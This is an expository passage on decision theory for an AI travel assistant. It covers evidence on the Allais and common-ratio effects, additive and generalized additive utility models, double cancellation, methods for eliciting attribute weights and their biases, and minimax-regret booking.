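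McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. Participants stated the sure sum that they considered as good as a risky lottery. They also stated the sum that would make the two options equally good if the probabilities of both were reduced by the same factor. Under expected utility, the two sums are equal. Across 900 participants, the sums did not differ systematically in the way a common-ratio preference would produce.

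Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that stated amounts are also biased. If a person's utility for money is curved, symmetric noise in utility becomes lopsided when converted into dollars, so the average answers to the two questions can differ even for someone who obeys independence. They recommend checking whether the majority switches. In the example above, the safer option keeps its majority in both choices (88 and 62 percent), so such noise cannot imitate the effect under this test. By this stricter standard, 41 percent of the 143 common-ratio designs show the usual effect and 7 percent show the reverse.

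In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, however, the same test gives 10 percent each way. The amounts and probabilities they used may be part of the reason. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who violates independence by distorting probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes, and found that only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities made this person switch. In the rest, the person usually preferred one option too strongly for the distortion to change the choice.

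The assistant has to model one person rather than the majority of a group, so the most relevant evidence is Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues' *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. They gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each pair 11 times, and recorded how long every choice took. Every student chose inconsistently at least once. But people decide faster when one option is clearly better, so response times help to separate preference from noise. If, for every time limit, a student chose the first lottery within that limit at least as often as the second, and more often for some limit, then every model that fits the data must give the first lottery the higher utility, provided the model's noise averages out to zero.

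This test gave an answer for 89 percent of the pairs. The table shows how many students truly preferred the riskier lottery, among those whose preferences were clear in both choices.

| Common-ratio set | When the other option was certain | After scaling down both options |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| II | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| III | 14.4% | 51.6% |

Shifts this large are hard to explain as carelessness. The Allais-type choices gave weaker results, with a shift of 15 to 18 points in two sets and none in the third. The method would still count a constant bias towards sure things as a preference, whether or not that preference is a mistake. But for some people and some lotteries, independence fails in a way that more data will not fix. A single switch, however, is poor evidence that a particular user is one of these people.

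### Two questions, two utilities

In the standard gamble, the assistant fixes an outcome and asks the user for a probability. It could instead fix the probability and ask for a sure amount. Suppose the user says that a sure airline refund of $160 is as good as a 50 percent chance of a $400 refund. If $400 has utility 1 and no refund has utility 0, then $160 has utility 0.5. If the assistant later asks what chance of $400 is as good as a sure $160, a consistent user has to say 50 percent.

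In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this kind of check on the same people in four experiments. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2007) report in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* that the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities. The user above might answer 60 percent, which would give $160 a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. A distorted sense of probability cannot explain the gap by itself, because a user who treats 50 percent as if it were 40 would do so in both questions. Something about the form of the question must change the answer.

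The gap does not always appear. *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results* compared the two methods for gambles over length and quality of life and found no difference on average.

Distorted probabilities can also explain why, as McCord and de Neufville found, utilities from sure-amount questions depend on which probability the questions use. In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) they proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles, since people seem to treat certainty as special. For the wedding guest, the assistant could offer a choice between a 50 percent chance of B on time and a chance p of A on time, with A late otherwise in both. Indifference means that 0.5 × u(B on time) = p, so if the guest is indifferent at p = 0.45, the utility of B on time is 0.9. This method suits flights well, because a sure-amount question would assume that B is certain to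 be on time, which no real ticket guarantees.

Some inconsistencies remain even when no option is certain. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value lotteries in four formats, none of which involved a sure payment. The table shows which lottery in each pair ranked higher in most people's valuations.

| Format of the valuation | 2% chance of $30 or 20% chance of $3 | 18% chance of $30 or 20% chance of $27 |
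|---|---|---|
| An amount paid with 20% chance | 2% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $27 |
| An amount paid with 50% chance | 2% chance of $30 | 18% chance of $30 |
| A chance of winning $30 | 20% chance of $3 | 18% chance of $30 |
| A chance of winning $40 | 20% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $27 |

In the first and third formats the value of one lottery in each pair is obvious (a 20 percent chance of $3 is worth exactly $3 paid with a 20 percent chance), so Shubatt and Yang filled it in without asking. The other two formats still give contradictory results on both pairs. Their explanation is that people are unsure how a lottery compares with very different ones, and their answers drift towards the range where the comparison is hardest. Differences between valuations can still be informative if the comparisons are equally hard. They judge that this is true of McGranaghan and colleagues' paired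 valuations, so the dispute over that method remains open. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, also found that answers to common-ratio problems change with the task.

However, the assistant may not need an exact utility. If u(B late) is 0.6, ticket B beats ticket A when 0.9 × u(B on time) + 0.06 is above 0.80, or when u(B on time) is above about 0.82. If one question format gives 0.90 and another 0.84, the assistant books B either way. If the second format gives 0.78, the choice of ticket depends on the format, and averaging the two values would hide the disagreement. The assistant would do better to describe both tickets, with their prices, landing times and risks of delay, and let the user choose.

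## Splitting utility into one term per attribute

The standard gamble needs a separate series of questions for every outcome. That is practical for the wedding guest's four outcomes but not for a catalogue of flights. Suppose the flights differ in number of stops (3 levels), time of day (3 levels), price (5 levels) and duration (5 levels). There are then 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 possible flights. If the utility of a flight is the sum of one term per attribute, the assistant can score all of them with only 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 numbers, one for each level.

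The assistant can set the worst level of each attribute to 0 and pick one unit for the whole scale, which leaves 11 of these 16 numbers to learn. Without additivity, it would have to learn 223. Additivity also makes the questions easier, because the user can think about one attribute while the others stay the same. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, note that people have trouble weighing more than five or six attributes at once, and say additive models are popular because they are easy to assess.

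### What a sum assumes

Suppose two flights both leave in the morning and have no stops. Under an additive utility, their terms for time of day and stops are equal and cancel, so only price and duration decide which flight scores higher. If both flights left at night and had one stop instead, those terms would still cancel, and the same flight would score higher. This argument works for any attributes on which two flights agree, so an additive utility implies preferential independence.

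The condition covers trade-offs as well as single attributes. The user who would pay $50 to cut two hours from a daytime flight, but not from an overnight one, may still prefer cheaper flights and shorter flights at any time of day. Questions that vary one attribute at a time would then not reveal the interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, call the one-attribute version of the condition weak independence and point out that it does not imply the full condition. To find the interaction, the assistant has to ask the user to trade price against duration at one departure time and then again at another.

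Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe what a sum looks like on a graph. If utility is a sum, plotting it against price with one curve for each duration gives curves that are vertical shifts of one another, so the gap between any two is the same at every price. With only two attributes, preferential independence requires much less. The curves must not cross, but the gap between them can vary with price.

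### Double cancellation

When options differ only in price and duration, a user's preferences can satisfy preferential independence and still have no additive utility. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with a ranking of nine options, which is given here for flights, with 1 as the best.

| | 3 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $300 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| $400 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

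The user prefers the cheaper of two equally long flights and the shorter of two equally expensive ones, which is all that preferential independence requires here. But a sum of one term for price and one for duration can't reproduce the user's ranking. The user ranks the $400 flight of 5 hours seventh and the $300 flight of 8 hours eighth, so cutting the duration from 8 hours to 5 is worth a price increase from $300 to $400. The user also ranks the $300 flight of 3 hours second and the $200 flight of 5 hours third, so cutting the duration from 5 hours to 3 is worth an increase from $200 to $300. In a sum, these two preferences would imply that cutting the duration from 8 hours to 3 is worth an increase from $200 to $400. Yet the user ranks the $200 flight of 8 hours fourth and the $400 flight of 3 hours sixth.

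The condition that this ranking violates is double cancellation. Let a, b and c be levels of one attribute and p, q and r levels of the other. If (a, q) is at least as good as (b, r), and (b, p) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, p) must be at least as good as (c, r). To see why a sum implies this, write v for the first term and w for the second:

v(a) + w(q) ≥ v(b) + w(r)

v(b) + w(p) ≥ v(c) + w(q)

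Adding the two lines and cancelling v(b) and w(q), which appear on both sides, gives v(a) + w(p) ≥ v(c) + w(r). In the example, a = $400, b = $300, c = $200, p = 3 hours, q = 5 hours and r = 8 hours.

Textbooks often state a version called the Thomsen condition, which replaces "at least as good as" with "exactly as good as" throughout. This version cannot reveal the problem here, because no two of the nine flights are tied.

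In *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) considered every ranking of a two-attribute grid without ties that places a better level above a worse one, other things equal. They counted how many of these rankings a sum can represent.

| Levels of the two attributes | Possible rankings | Rankings that fit a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 42 | 36 (86%) |
| 3 and 4 | 462 | 295 (64%) |
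| 3 and 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 (43%) |
| 4 and 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 (28%) |
| 3 and 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 (27%) |

If one attribute has only two levels, every such ranking can be represented by a sum of one term per attribute. The percentages are shares of rankings, and people's preferences are not random draws from the list, so the share of people whose preferences fit a sum could differ. Still, the percentages show that "cheaper is better and shorter is better" is a much weaker assumption than additivity, especially on large grids.

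On larger grids, even double cancellation does not guarantee that a sum fits the ranking. Of the 17,364 four-by-four rankings that no sum fits, 932 satisfy it. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* gives a four-by-four ranking with three ties that would imply a fourth in any sum, but the person strictly prefers one of the two options in the fourth pair. Longer chains of comparisons produce further conditions, and Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no finite list of them is sufficient for every finite set of options.

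### Three or more attributes

A third attribute can make double cancellation unnecessary as a separate axiom. Suppose the flights also differ in baggage allowance, and preferential independence holds for every group of attributes. Suppose also that a $300 ticket with some reduced allowance is exactly as good as a $400 ticket with the standard allowance. By independence, this tie holds for any duration the two flights share.

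The user's first judgement was that $400 and 5 hours beats $300 and 8 hours, with standard baggage on both. Replace the $400 ticket with its equivalent, and $300, 5 hours and reduced baggage beats $300, 8 hours and standard baggage. The price is now the same on both sides, so independence allows it to change to $200 on both. The assistant can then build this chain:

1. $400, 3 hours and standard baggage is as good as $300, 3 hours and reduced baggage, by the choice of allowance.
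2. That flight beats $200, 5 hours and reduced baggage, by the user's second judgement, since the allowance is the same on both sides.
3. That flight in turn beats $200, 8 hours and standard baggage, as just derived.

By transitivity, the $400, 3-hour flight ranks above the $200, 8-hour flight, as double cancellation requires. A user with the ranking in the grid would therefore have to violate independence somewhere once the comparisons included baggage.

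The argument relies on finding an allowance that produces an exact tie. To ensure that such ties exist, the general theorem assumes restricted solvability. This means that if one level of an attribute makes a flight better than some other flight, and another level makes it worse, a level in between makes the two equally good. The theorem also assumes that at least three attributes matter to the user. Given these two assumptions, an additive utility exists if and only if the preferences are an independent weak order and satisfy an Archimedean condition. The Archimedean condition means that steps of equal value along one attribute cannot go on forever without passing any given level. With only two attributes, the theorem also needs the Thomsen condition.

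Solvability is plausible for price but not for stops, because the number of stops must be a whole number. Gonzales proves that solvability for two attributes can be enough if the preferences also satisfy additional axioms that link the other attributes to those two.

When the theorem applies, the user's ranking fixes each term up to its zero point and a unit that all terms share. An ordinary ranking fixes less, because cubing a utility function leaves the ranking unchanged. Here the additive form rules out cubing, because the cube of a sum is generally not a sum of one term per attribute. The assistant can therefore compare the step from 8 hours to 5 with the step from 5 hours to 3 by finding how much extra money offsets each. On a small grid the terms are less certain, because many sums may fit the same ranking.

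### Testing a set of answers

The assistant will only ever have a finite number of answers, which it can test directly. Each answer is a linear inequality in the unknown level values. For example, if the user prefers $300 and 3 hours to $200 and 5 hours, then

v($300) + w(3) ≥ v($200) + w(5) + ε,

where ε is a margin that is the same for every strict preference. An answer of "equal" becomes an equation without the margin. The assistant restricts all level values to lie between 0 and 1, so that it cannot enlarge the margin simply by stretching the scale, and then looks for the values that make ε as large as possible. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is an additive utility that fits every answer. If it is zero, no additive utility does.

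For the grid of nine flights, three of the inequalities are enough to settle the matter:

v($400) + w(5) ≥ v($300) + w(8) + ε

v($300) + w(3) ≥ v($200) + w(5) + ε

v($200) + w(8) ≥ v($400) + w(3) + ε

Each level appears once on the left and once on the right, so adding the lines cancels the levels and leaves 0 ≥ 3ε, which means ε cannot be positive. Every failure of the test has a proof of this kind, in which a set of answers, some possibly repeated, uses each level equally often on both sides. The assistant can use this proof to identify which answers conflict.

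The test does not need a complete ranking, and the questions need not cover every combination of levels. A continuous attribute such as price can have a term made of straight segments, as in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026). A few answers are easy to fit, so passing the test early on is weak evidence about flights outside the data. Failing it is also weak evidence against a sum if users sometimes answer carelessly, since one mistake can rule out every sum.

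### Additive for rankings, not for gambles

Suppose a user rates a flight's comfort x and its food y, each from 1 to 3, and has the utility function u = xy. Taking logarithms does not change which flight scores higher, and log(xy) = log x + log y, so the user's ranking of confirmed flights has an additive utility. The user would therefore pass every test described so far.

The assistant now offers two gambles. The first gives (1, 1) or (3, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. In both, comfort has an even chance of being 1 or 3, and so does food. With u = xy, the first gamble has an average utility of (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 and the second (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so the user prefers the first. The sum of logarithms gives both gambles the same average, log 3.

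An assistant that had learned the sum of logarithms from confirmed flights could choose wrongly when one of the options is a gamble. Suppose the user can take either the first gamble or a confirmed flight at (2, 2). The user would take the gamble, because its expected utility is 5 and the confirmed flight's utility is 4. The assistant would book the confirmed flight, because its sum of logarithms is log 4 and the gamble's expected value is only log 3. Only changes to a utility function's zero point and scale preserve all preferences between gambles, and taking logarithms is a different kind of change.

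*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) defines additivity in terms of hypothetical gambles. In the form that Braziunas and Boutilier use, an expected-utility function is additive if and only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probabilities for the values of each attribute. Additivity implies this indifference because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each term depends only on the probabilities for that term's attribute.

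For the other direction, take two attributes and choose a reference flight (x₀, y₀). By Fishburn's condition, an even gamble between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) is as good as an even gamble between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). Setting the averages equal and doubling them gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀).

The first term on the right depends only on x, the second only on y, and the third is a constant, so u is a sum.

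Fishburn's condition is demanding because it excludes any concern about whether good things happen together. Suppose the wedding guest has packed a suit in a suitcase. With one airline, guest and suitcase either both arrive on time or both arrive late, with equal probability. With another, exactly one of them arrives on time, and it is equally likely to be either. Guest and suitcase each have a 50 percent chance of arriving on time with either airline, but a guest who needs the suit at the wedding will prefer the first. The same guest's ranking of the four certain outcomes may still fit a sum.

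### Where preferences interact

The guest and the suitcase are complements, because having both is worth more than the sum of the separate gains. Substitutes are worth less together than that sum. For example, a lounge pass adds little to a nonstop flight. Some interactions even reverse a preference. Bouyssou and Pirlot's gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so neither wine is better in itself.

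Thresholds are another source of interaction. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, discuss scheduling problems in which people judge a plan by its weakest aspect. Suppose a traveller judges flights this way, and two flights both score 0.6 for comfort but score 0.5 and 0.7 for punctuality. Their weakest scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the traveller prefers the second. If comfort drops to 0.3 on both, the weakest score is 0.3 for each, and the traveller is indifferent. The preference between the flights therefore depends on the comfort score they share, which is impossible if utility is a sum of one term per attribute.

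For example, the EuroQol health questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each at one of three levels, so 15 levels combine into 243 health states. *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (Dolan, 1997) uses valuations by about 3,000 people in Britain to estimate a value for every state, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In the fitted model, extreme pain alone lowers the value by 0.736, and extreme anxiety alone lowers it by 0.586. These losses add up to 1.322, but the model lowers the value by only 0.972 when both problems are present. Much of the difference comes from a deduction of 0.269 that applies once if any problem is extreme, so a second extreme problem lowers the value by less than it would alone.

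Some apparent interactions between attributes are only diminishing returns. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention someone who prefers three pairs of pants to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. This person cannot value every pair of pants equally, but a sum still fits if the first three pairs are worth 5 in total, the next three add 1, and three jackets are worth 4. Additional pants are worth less to this person regardless of how many jackets they have.

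Many decision analysts blame real interactions on a poor choice of attributes. For the day-and-night flight user, the assistant could replace duration and departure time with a single attribute, "waking hours lost", and might then find that an additive utility function fits. This is often good practice, but it does not prove that preferences are fundamentally additive, because merging the attributes involved always removes an interaction. In the extreme case, the whole flight becomes one attribute and additivity places no constraint on preferences.

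### Why a sum often predicts well anyway

An additive utility can predict nearly every choice even when it doesn't fit all of a user's preferences. No additive utility fits all 36 pairs in the grid of nine flights. But if $200, $300 and $400 have the values 5.5, 3.5 and 0, and 3, 5 and 8 hours have the values 4, 1 and 0, the sums predict 35 of the 36 preferences correctly. The only error is in the order of the flights ranked seventh and eighth.

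Sums can also come close to the utilities themselves. Suppose u = xy, with x and y each running from 1 to 5 and all 25 combinations equally common. The best additive approximation is 3x + 3y − 9, which accounts for 90 percent of the variance in u. Raising x always increases u, though by more when y is high, and the sum captures the average increase. In the wine example, if a matching meal is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, beef and fish are equally good on average, and so are red and white wine. The best sum therefore gives all four meals the same score and explains none of the variance. For prediction, the size of an interaction matters less than whether it reverses the order of an attribute's levels.

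The best-known evidence for simple linear models comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compared weighted sums with expert or trained judges in five studies, on tasks such as predicting students' grades. Even equally weighted sums predicted better than the average judge in all five. In one study, the experimenters defined the true worth of ellipses by multiplying three features in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true worth. The studies tested predictions of outcomes, not of one person's choices, so they support linear models as approximations but do not show that preferences are additive.

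Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate weights either. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a learner can efficiently predict new comparisons when the true utility is linear and the answers contain no errors. For many distributions of questions, however, it cannot recover the weights, even approximately. It can do so if it chooses the questions itself. An assistant that only watches which flights a user books may therefore predict the next booking well but misjudge how much the user would pay to save an hour.

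### Letting attributes interact

When a sum predicts badly, the assistant can give interacting attributes a joint term. For the day-and-night user, it could keep separate terms for price and stops but use a table with a value for each combination of duration and time of day. The utility then needs 5 + 3 + 15 = 23 numbers, which is more than the 16 for four separate terms but far fewer than the 225 for a full table.

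A generalized additive utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a group of attributes, where the groups may overlap. Fishburn's condition then applies to groups rather than single attributes, so the user must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination of values within each group.

*Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with overlapping groups of attributes. A diner chooses beef or fish, red or white wine, and mustard or lemon. The diner prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. No sum of three separate terms, one per attribute, can represent these preferences, but a sum of two tables, one per group, can.

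| Main dish | Red wine | White wine | Lemon | Mustard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fish | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

One table contains the wine columns, and the other contains the lemon and mustard columns. Beef with red wine and mustard scores 5 + 7 = 12, and fish with white wine and lemon scores 4 + 5 = 9.

The extra flexibility makes the numbers harder to interpret. Adding 10 to both wine values for beef and subtracting 10 from its lemon and mustard sauce values leaves every meal's total unchanged, but makes beef look much better in one table and much worse in the other. Braziunas and Boutilier fix the values by choosing a reference outcome and asking about each group while holding the attributes that share a term with it at their reference levels. To put the groups on a common scale, the assistant also needs the utilities of two complete outcomes for each group.

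*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) partly solves the interpretation problem for models with at most two attributes per term. If a better level of each attribute never makes an option worse, the terms can always be chosen so that they are never negative and, like the total, never decrease as a level improves. The diner's tables cannot have this property, because neither wine is always better.

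Multilinear utilities take a different approach. They keep one curve per attribute but add products of the curves. For two attributes, with each curve running from 0 to 1, the formula is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂u₁u₂.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales derive the formula from mutual utility independence, which means that preferences over gambles on one attribute do not depend on the fixed level of the other. The attributes are complements if k is positive and substitutes if k is negative. If k = 0, the formula is a sum. For the wedding guest, suppose that arriving on time without the suitcase is worth 0.3, the suitcase arriving on time without the guest is worth 0.2, and both arriving on time is worth 1. The product term then adds the remaining 0.5. The airline that delivers both or neither is worth 0.5 on average, and the airline that delivers exactly one is worth 0.25.

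With more attributes, utility independence has two versions. If it holds for every group of attributes, a single constant k governs all the interactions. This version needs fewer constants, but it still implies preferential independence, so it cannot represent the day-and-night user. If utility independence holds only for each attribute separately, every group of attributes can have its own constant. This version can represent that user, but it needs 7 constants for three attributes and 15 for four. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa therefore advised using only the additive and single-constant forms for four or more attributes. Neither version can represent the diner's taste in wine, because utility independence does not allow the preferred level of one attribute to depend on another.

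The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a sum has 10 parameters, a model that adds all pairs has 55, and a model with a term for every group has 1,023. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds only the groups needed to fit the user's answers. In one example, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together lowers the total by 10. This takes five parameters, one for each attribute and one for the group of three, while allowing all groups of up to three attributes would take 14.

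More than one simplest grouping of the attributes may fit a user's answers. Bigot and colleagues found a ranking over four attributes that fits either three overlapping pairs or one pair and one triple, and neither grouping can be simplified further. A grouping that fits the answers therefore may not reflect how the user thinks. Gilbert and colleagues predict a preference only when all the simplest models that fit the answers imply it. If those models differed about a flight, an assistant would have reason to ask another question before booking.

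## Asking the questions that fix an additive utility

Flights A, B and C scored 0.64, 0.60 and 0.40 using weights of 0.4 for price, 0.4 for duration and 0.2 for departure time, with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1. The assistant has to get these weights and scales from the user. Keeney and Raiffa's classic procedure first scales each attribute separately, then finds the weights by asking the user to compare whole flights. The example below uses invented answers, with prices from $200 to $400, durations from 3 to 8 hours and departures from 06:00 to 10:00.

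### Scaling one attribute

The assistant asks which end of each range the user prefers. The better ends ($200, 3 hours and 10:00) get a value of 1 and the worse ends get 0.

The assistant can assign values to the durations in between by midvalue splitting, which Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) describe step by step in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*. The assistant suggests a duration, say 5 hours, and asks whether going from 8 hours to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 3. If the user finds the first improvement bigger, the assistant suggests something longer than 5 hours. If they settle on 5.5 hours, that duration gets a value of 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives 7 hours a value of 0.25 and 4.25 hours a value of 0.75. As a check, the user should find going from 7 hours to 5.5 as good as going from 5.5 to 4.25. Straight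 lines between these points give 5 hours a value of 0.6.

A ranking of flights doesn't measure the size of an improvement, so the definition of a midvalue uses trades. Two improvements are equal if the user would give up the same amount of another attribute for either. Suppose the user finds a $300 flight of 8 hours as good as a $400 flight of 5.5 hours, and a $300 flight of 5.5 hours as good as a $400 flight of 3 hours. If utility is additive, paying $400 instead of $300 lowers it by the same amount both times. The two cuts in duration must therefore raise utility equally, so 5.5 hours is the midvalue, halfway in utility between 8 hours and 3 hours.

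Suppose similar questions show that 07:00 has a value of 0.5, that 08:00 has a value of 0.75, and that every $50 matters equally to this user, so $250 has a value of 0.75.

### Finding the weights

A flight with the best level of one attribute and the worst levels of the others has a utility equal to that attribute's weight, because all the other terms are 0. The assistant therefore asks the user to rank three such flights:

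- $200, 8 hours, 06:00
- $400, 3 hours, 06:00
- $400, 8 hours, 10:00

Suppose the user finds the first two equally good and prefers both to the third. Price and duration then have equal weights. The assistant then raises the price of the first flight until the user finds it exactly as good as the third. If this happens at $300, which has a value of 0.5, departure time has half the weight of price. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 0.4 for price, 0.4 for duration and 0.2 for departure time.

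The assistant can now predict a choice between two flights the user has never seen. Flight F costs $250, takes 7 hours and leaves at 08:00, so it scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. Flight G costs $350, takes 4.25 hours and leaves at 07:00, so it scores 0.50. The assistant predicts that the user will choose F.

| Step | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Ask once which duration is better | Preferential independence: the answer is the same at every price and departure time |
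| Find the duration halfway in value | Additivity: a given price increase costs the same utility at every duration. Solvability: a halfway duration exists |
| Find the price that makes two flights equally good | Completeness: the user can compare them. Solvability: such a price exists |
| Compare duration and departure time only through price | Transitivity: two trades against price imply a trade between the other two |
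| Predict the choice between F and G | All of the above |

If the user compares improvements directly, without any trade, the assistant also needs difference independence to hold. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, define this as the strength of preference between two levels of an attribute not depending on the other attributes. A user's choices between confirmed flights cannot establish this, because they show only how the user ranks the flights.

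### Weights that ignore the range

A weight is meaningful only relative to a range of values. Price has a weight of 0.4 in the example because saving $200 is worth 0.4. Suppose the only flights left cost between $290 and $310, while durations and departure times vary as much as before. The price range is a tenth as wide, so the largest possible saving is worth only 0.04 on the old scale. To make the weights add up to 1 again, the assistant divides each by 0.04 + 0.4 + 0.2, which gives price a weight of about 0.06.

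People adjust their weights too little. Suppose the user lowers the weight of price only to 0.3 and still considers duration twice as important as departure time. The assistant would infer that cutting the duration from 8 hours to 3 is worth about $31 to this user, when it is worth $200.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people's adjustments were smaller than the theory requires under both methods they tested. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 if a weight does not change and 1 if it changes as much as it should. The user above would score 0.40. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected results from several studies. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value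 Models* (1995), the index depended on the question:

| Question about weights | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ("How important is price?") | 0.12 |
| Swing ("How much does going from the worst price to the best matter?") | 0.62 |
| Trade-off ("What price would make these two equally good?") | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Even an index of 0.62 can lead to a bad choice. In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive is the best on everything except price, but if the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 points to 3.0. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights that an index of 0.62 implies, the cheapest still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94.

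Monat recommends global scales, whose ends are the best and worst levels the user can imagine, over local scales, whose ends come from the current menu. Global scales did better than local scales in two of Monat's three experiments and equally well in the third. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that importance weights based on a range people had in mind were no better than weights based on stated ranges. A fixed scale still has a clear advantage for the flight assistant, because the user gives the weights once and doesn't have to adjust them when the menu changes. The assistant should still state the ends of the scale when it asks for the weights.

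### Choosing a type of question

Weights from trade-off questions adjust best to the range of an attribute, but the questions are hard to answer and have a bias of their own. When the assistant starts at $400 and lowers the price until two flights are equally good, the user may stop too early. Stopping at $320 instead of $300 would reduce the weight of departure time from 0.20 to 0.17. Sun and colleagues tested for this kind of anchoring with 336 people choosing apartments and found that the weights depended significantly on which attribute the questions used as a reference. Comparing every attribute with both the most and the least important one reduced the bias, because the two sets of questions shift the weights of the remaining attributes in opposite directions.

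Midvalue splitting has a similar problem. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 320 people valued rents and commuting distances, and the analyst's first suggestion changed the resulting scales. The bias was smaller when the analyst suggested nothing, or suggested both a low and a high starting point. The built-in check can miss this bias because someone whose midvalues have all shifted in the same direction can still give consistent answers.

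| Question | Effort | Information | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Low | A number for each attribute, often with no clear range | Barely responds to range; people tend to give attributes equal weights |
| Standard gamble | High | A utility that also applies to uncertain flights | Mixes in feelings about risk; answers vary with the form of the question |
| Trade-off | High | An equation linking two weights | Anchoring on the starting level; responds too little to range |
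| Pairwise choice | Low | Which of two flights is better, but not by how much | Careless errors; choices can depend on what else is on offer |

*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) studied the tendency towards equal weights in the first row, known as the "equalizing bias". The context effect in the last row can be large. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) estimated that the average participant would pay around 17 percent more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

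The assistant also has to be careful when it combines question types. A standard gamble may give a different scale from midvalue splitting even if the user makes no mistakes, because a user can have an additive utility for confirmed flights but not for gambles.

Users sometimes volunteer a trade-off. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, gives the example of a traveller who would pay $50 more for a ticket to save an hour. McGeachie treats such statements as constraints on how fast utility changes, so a program can start with whatever the user has said instead of a full interview. But the rate may change with the length of the trip. The traveller would pay $50 to go from 8 hours to 7, but would pay the next $50 only to save another hour and a half.

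### Booking before the weights are known

The full procedure is often unnecessary. Viappiani argues in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation* that classic methods ask difficult questions and often measure utility more precisely than the decision requires. The assistant can instead ask one question at a time, update its beliefs about the utility function after each answer, and stop when it knows enough to make a recommendation.

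One version of the loop keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far. Suppose the assistant knows the scales and that departure time has a weight of 0.2, but knows only that the weight of price is between 0.2 and 0.6. Duration has the remaining weight. The regret of booking a flight is how much utility the user loses compared with the best flight on the menu. A flight's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, because the difference between two flights' scores changes linearly with price's weight.

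| Flight | Utility if price has weight 0.2 | Utility if price has weight 0.6 | Regret at 0.2 | Regret at 0.6 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the assistant would book A, the flight with the smallest maximum regret. The user might prefer B, but booking A would lose them at most 0.14 in utility.

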